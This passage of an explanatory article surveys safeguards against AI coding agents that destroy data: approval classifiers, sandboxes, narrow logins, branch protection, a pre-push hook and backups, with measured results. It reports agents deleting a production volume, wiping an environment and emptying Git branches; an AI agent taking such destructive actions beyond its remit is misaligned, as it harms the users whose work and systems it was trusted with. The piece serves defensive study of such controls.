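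Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task also had a harmless version, in which the same command ran a safe tool. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked the command in 1.0% of the harmless versions. Without the list of effects, the figures for the same approving model were 17.6% and 61.8%. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so this doesn't measure the version Anthropic ships.

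In one task, a command meant to update a database also dropped three tables. Caper detected that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part it needed. A system like this would probably also have detected the revert that deleted hundreds of files in the Karakun agent's clone.

The approval takes about 3.2 seconds per command and the container adds half a second, so 300 commands would take roughly 18 minutes longer. Caper can undo only what happens inside the container. It couldn't have restored the PocketOS volume, but with the network off, the agent couldn't have sent the request to delete it.

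### Limits on what the agent can reach

When Codex runs on a user's own machine, its default sandbox turns off network access and allows changes only in the current project. If a command can't run in the sandbox, the user can approve running it outside.

Those requests can become as tiresome as other prompts. Zhong and colleagues link 41 of their reports to sandboxes that didn't fit the work, for example because they blocked tests or builds, and found that repeated requests led people to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox that keeps the project writable also does little to protect the project itself. Among harmful cases where the researchers could tell how far the harm had spread, 42% reached beyond the project folder, and such a sandbox would do little about the other 58%.

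Narrow credentials protect systems that the agent reaches over a network. A login that can only read a database can't empty it, even if the agent misjudges what a command will do. The Stack reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro wiped a production environment in 2025, causing a 13-hour outage of a cost-tracking service in China. Amazon blamed the engineer for giving the agent overly broad permissions. Amazon makes the agent and so has an interest in blaming the engineer, but narrower permissions would still have limited the damage. Someone has to set up such logins and know exactly what each one allows, which PocketOS's founder did not do.

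For Git, the Karakun developer recommends starting with branch protection, a server-side rule that refuses direct or forced pushes to a branch, whatever machine or program they come from. The developer had left `main` unprotected to save time on small personal projects. With protection, the automated tests would have rejected both the broken configuration and the empty project, even if the developer had let the server merge passing changes automatically.

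The server can't distinguish an agent from its owner if both use the same login, so it has to block both or neither. Giving the agent a separate account lets the server block only the agent, and keeps the agent's mistakes from appearing under the owner's name.

The developer wanted to keep pushing small changes to personal projects without a separate account, so they wrote a pre-push hook, a small program that Git runs on the user's machine before a push. Claude Code and Codex attach a marker to every command they run, and any script the command starts inherits it. If the hook finds the marker, it refuses a push to `main`. It also refuses a forced push unless the local branch has at some point included the server's latest commit.

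The inherited marker is important because the Karakun agent's first bad push came from inside a script. A check on the agent's commands would have shown only that a test was starting. Git runs the hook when the push itself begins, even if a script started it.

With the hook installed, the developer repeated the emergency test six times. Each time, the agent pushed its fix to a separate branch and stopped for approval. In twelve more runs, the developer tested whether the agent would use an override reserved for the developer. In some of them, the developer claimed to be on a flight and gave the agent full authority to act. The agent never used the override, and it did not change `main` in any of the 18 runs.

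These samples are also small. If the hook had made no difference, both direct pushes to `main` would still have fallen among the seven runs without it about 7% of the time. 18 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 15%. But the argument for the hook doesn't rest on the runs alone, because the hook blocks a push whatever the agent has decided. The runs test whether the agent accepts being blocked. The developer warns that the hook is "not a wall" and protects a machine, not the repository.

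The table applies these limits to the earlier cases:

| Safeguard | Would have prevented | Would not have prevented | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox limited to the project, network off | Loss of a home directory, apart from the project itself; the PocketOS deletion | Overwritten edits inside the project | Blocks some tests and builds, and all network use until the user allows it |
| Login without the right to delete | The PocketOS deletion; the database emptied through Prisma | Losses on the user's own disk | Separate logins to create and maintain |
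| Branch protection on `main` | The two emptied branches; two sessions overwriting each other on `main` | The colleague's lost commit on `search`; the discarded rebase | Small changes need a pull request |
| Pre-push hook | The same accidents on `main`; the colleague's lost commit on `search` | The discarded rebase, which the agent pushed without force | Needs installing on each machine |

None of the four safeguards would have saved the rebase, because the agent discarded it with a valid local command inside the project folder. Protecting the `search` branch as well as `main` wouldn't have helped either, and it would have stopped programmers from pushing their own rebased work to `search`.

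### Getting the work back

If these limits fail, the user can recover only what was saved before the agent destroyed it. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could judge recovery, 31% of the losses were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 40% were at least partly permanent. People are probably more likely to report permanent losses, so these may make up a smaller share of all accidents.

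The reflog can often recover committed work, because it includes commits that an agent dropped by amending, rebasing or resetting. It can't restore uncommitted edits, untracked files or commits that the local copy never fetched.

By default, Git removes the entries for dropped commits after 30 days because, according to its documentation, most users want to clear out commits that no longer belong to the project. After an agent's mistake, the user needs those commits. The developer who lost a finished rebase would have a month to notice. A Git setting can lengthen this period or remove the limit, which uses some disk space.

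The reflog is also stored in the project's `.git` folder, which an agent can delete along with everything else. The clean-up that followed the Windows junctions destroyed part of that folder. PocketOS's ordinary backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. A backup needs to be in separate storage, with a login the agent doesn't have, so that the same mistake can't reach it. Railway's offsite copies met this condition, and PocketOS got its data back.

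Restoring from a separate backup still loses any changes made since that backup. With one backup a day, a deletion at a random moment loses an average of 12 hours of data. Hourly backups reduce that to 30 minutes but take more storage.

Saving the state before each command leaves almost no gap between the last save and a mistake, and researchers have built experimental systems that do this. *Planarian* (2026) describes one that takes snapshots of local and remote state, so that a user can return to an earlier version after an agent's mistake. Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, keeps all of the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent which files each command changed.

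Agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the user could still accept or reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and they interrupted the user less. A system like YoloFS would have kept the edits that Cursor's agent removed with `git restore`.

The user's final check is still necessary. When Wu and colleagues tried YoloFS on their own dangerous tasks, 35.3% ended in harm, because the agent often didn't undo what it had done. That figure appears not to account for a person reviewing the changes before they became permanent.

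### How much autonomy do the limits cost?

A team that makes its agent ask permission before every command will lose much of the benefit of having one, because people use agents so that they can leave them working. Anthropic reports that people who use auto mode on its team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. But the most productive programmers may be more likely to choose auto mode, so the figure doesn't show how much interruptions reduce output.

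Defenders of limits can reply that only hard-to-undo actions need a gate, and that these are rare. According to a Blockchain News summary of an Anthropic study, only 0.8% of the agent actions studied appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that runs 300 commands would stop two or three times. The share may be different for coding, because the study also covered other kinds of agents and one of its examples of an irreversible action is emailing a customer.

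*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, lets its coding agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking by default. The agents must ask before they write anywhere else in the home directory or submit a computation. Submitting requires confirmation even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

Requiring approval for actions that are hard to undo is a sound safeguard, but it assumes that somebody can identify those actions in advance. `git restore` can destroy an afternoon's uncommitted work, but it does no harm in a folder without uncommitted edits. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. In its experiments with files, Git and databases, recovery depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since. The paper's draft ratings also differed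 from the tools' own labels for 118 of 481 tools, so an approval gate that relied on those labels might ask about the wrong actions.

Asking for approval less often doesn't guarantee careful answers either. Anthropic's testers approved more than four out of five dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts in a session. Showing the consequence instead of the command would probably help, since most people would hesitate over a request to delete 723 files.

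A team can also make more actions reversible, so that fewer need a gate. If the harness saved uncommitted work before every Git command that might overwrite it, the agent could run `git restore` without asking. Railway similarly gives customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its API. A mistake like the one at PocketOS would still interrupt the business, but the customer could reverse it. The agent would then need to ask only before irreversible actions, such as emailing customers or deleting the last copy of a database.
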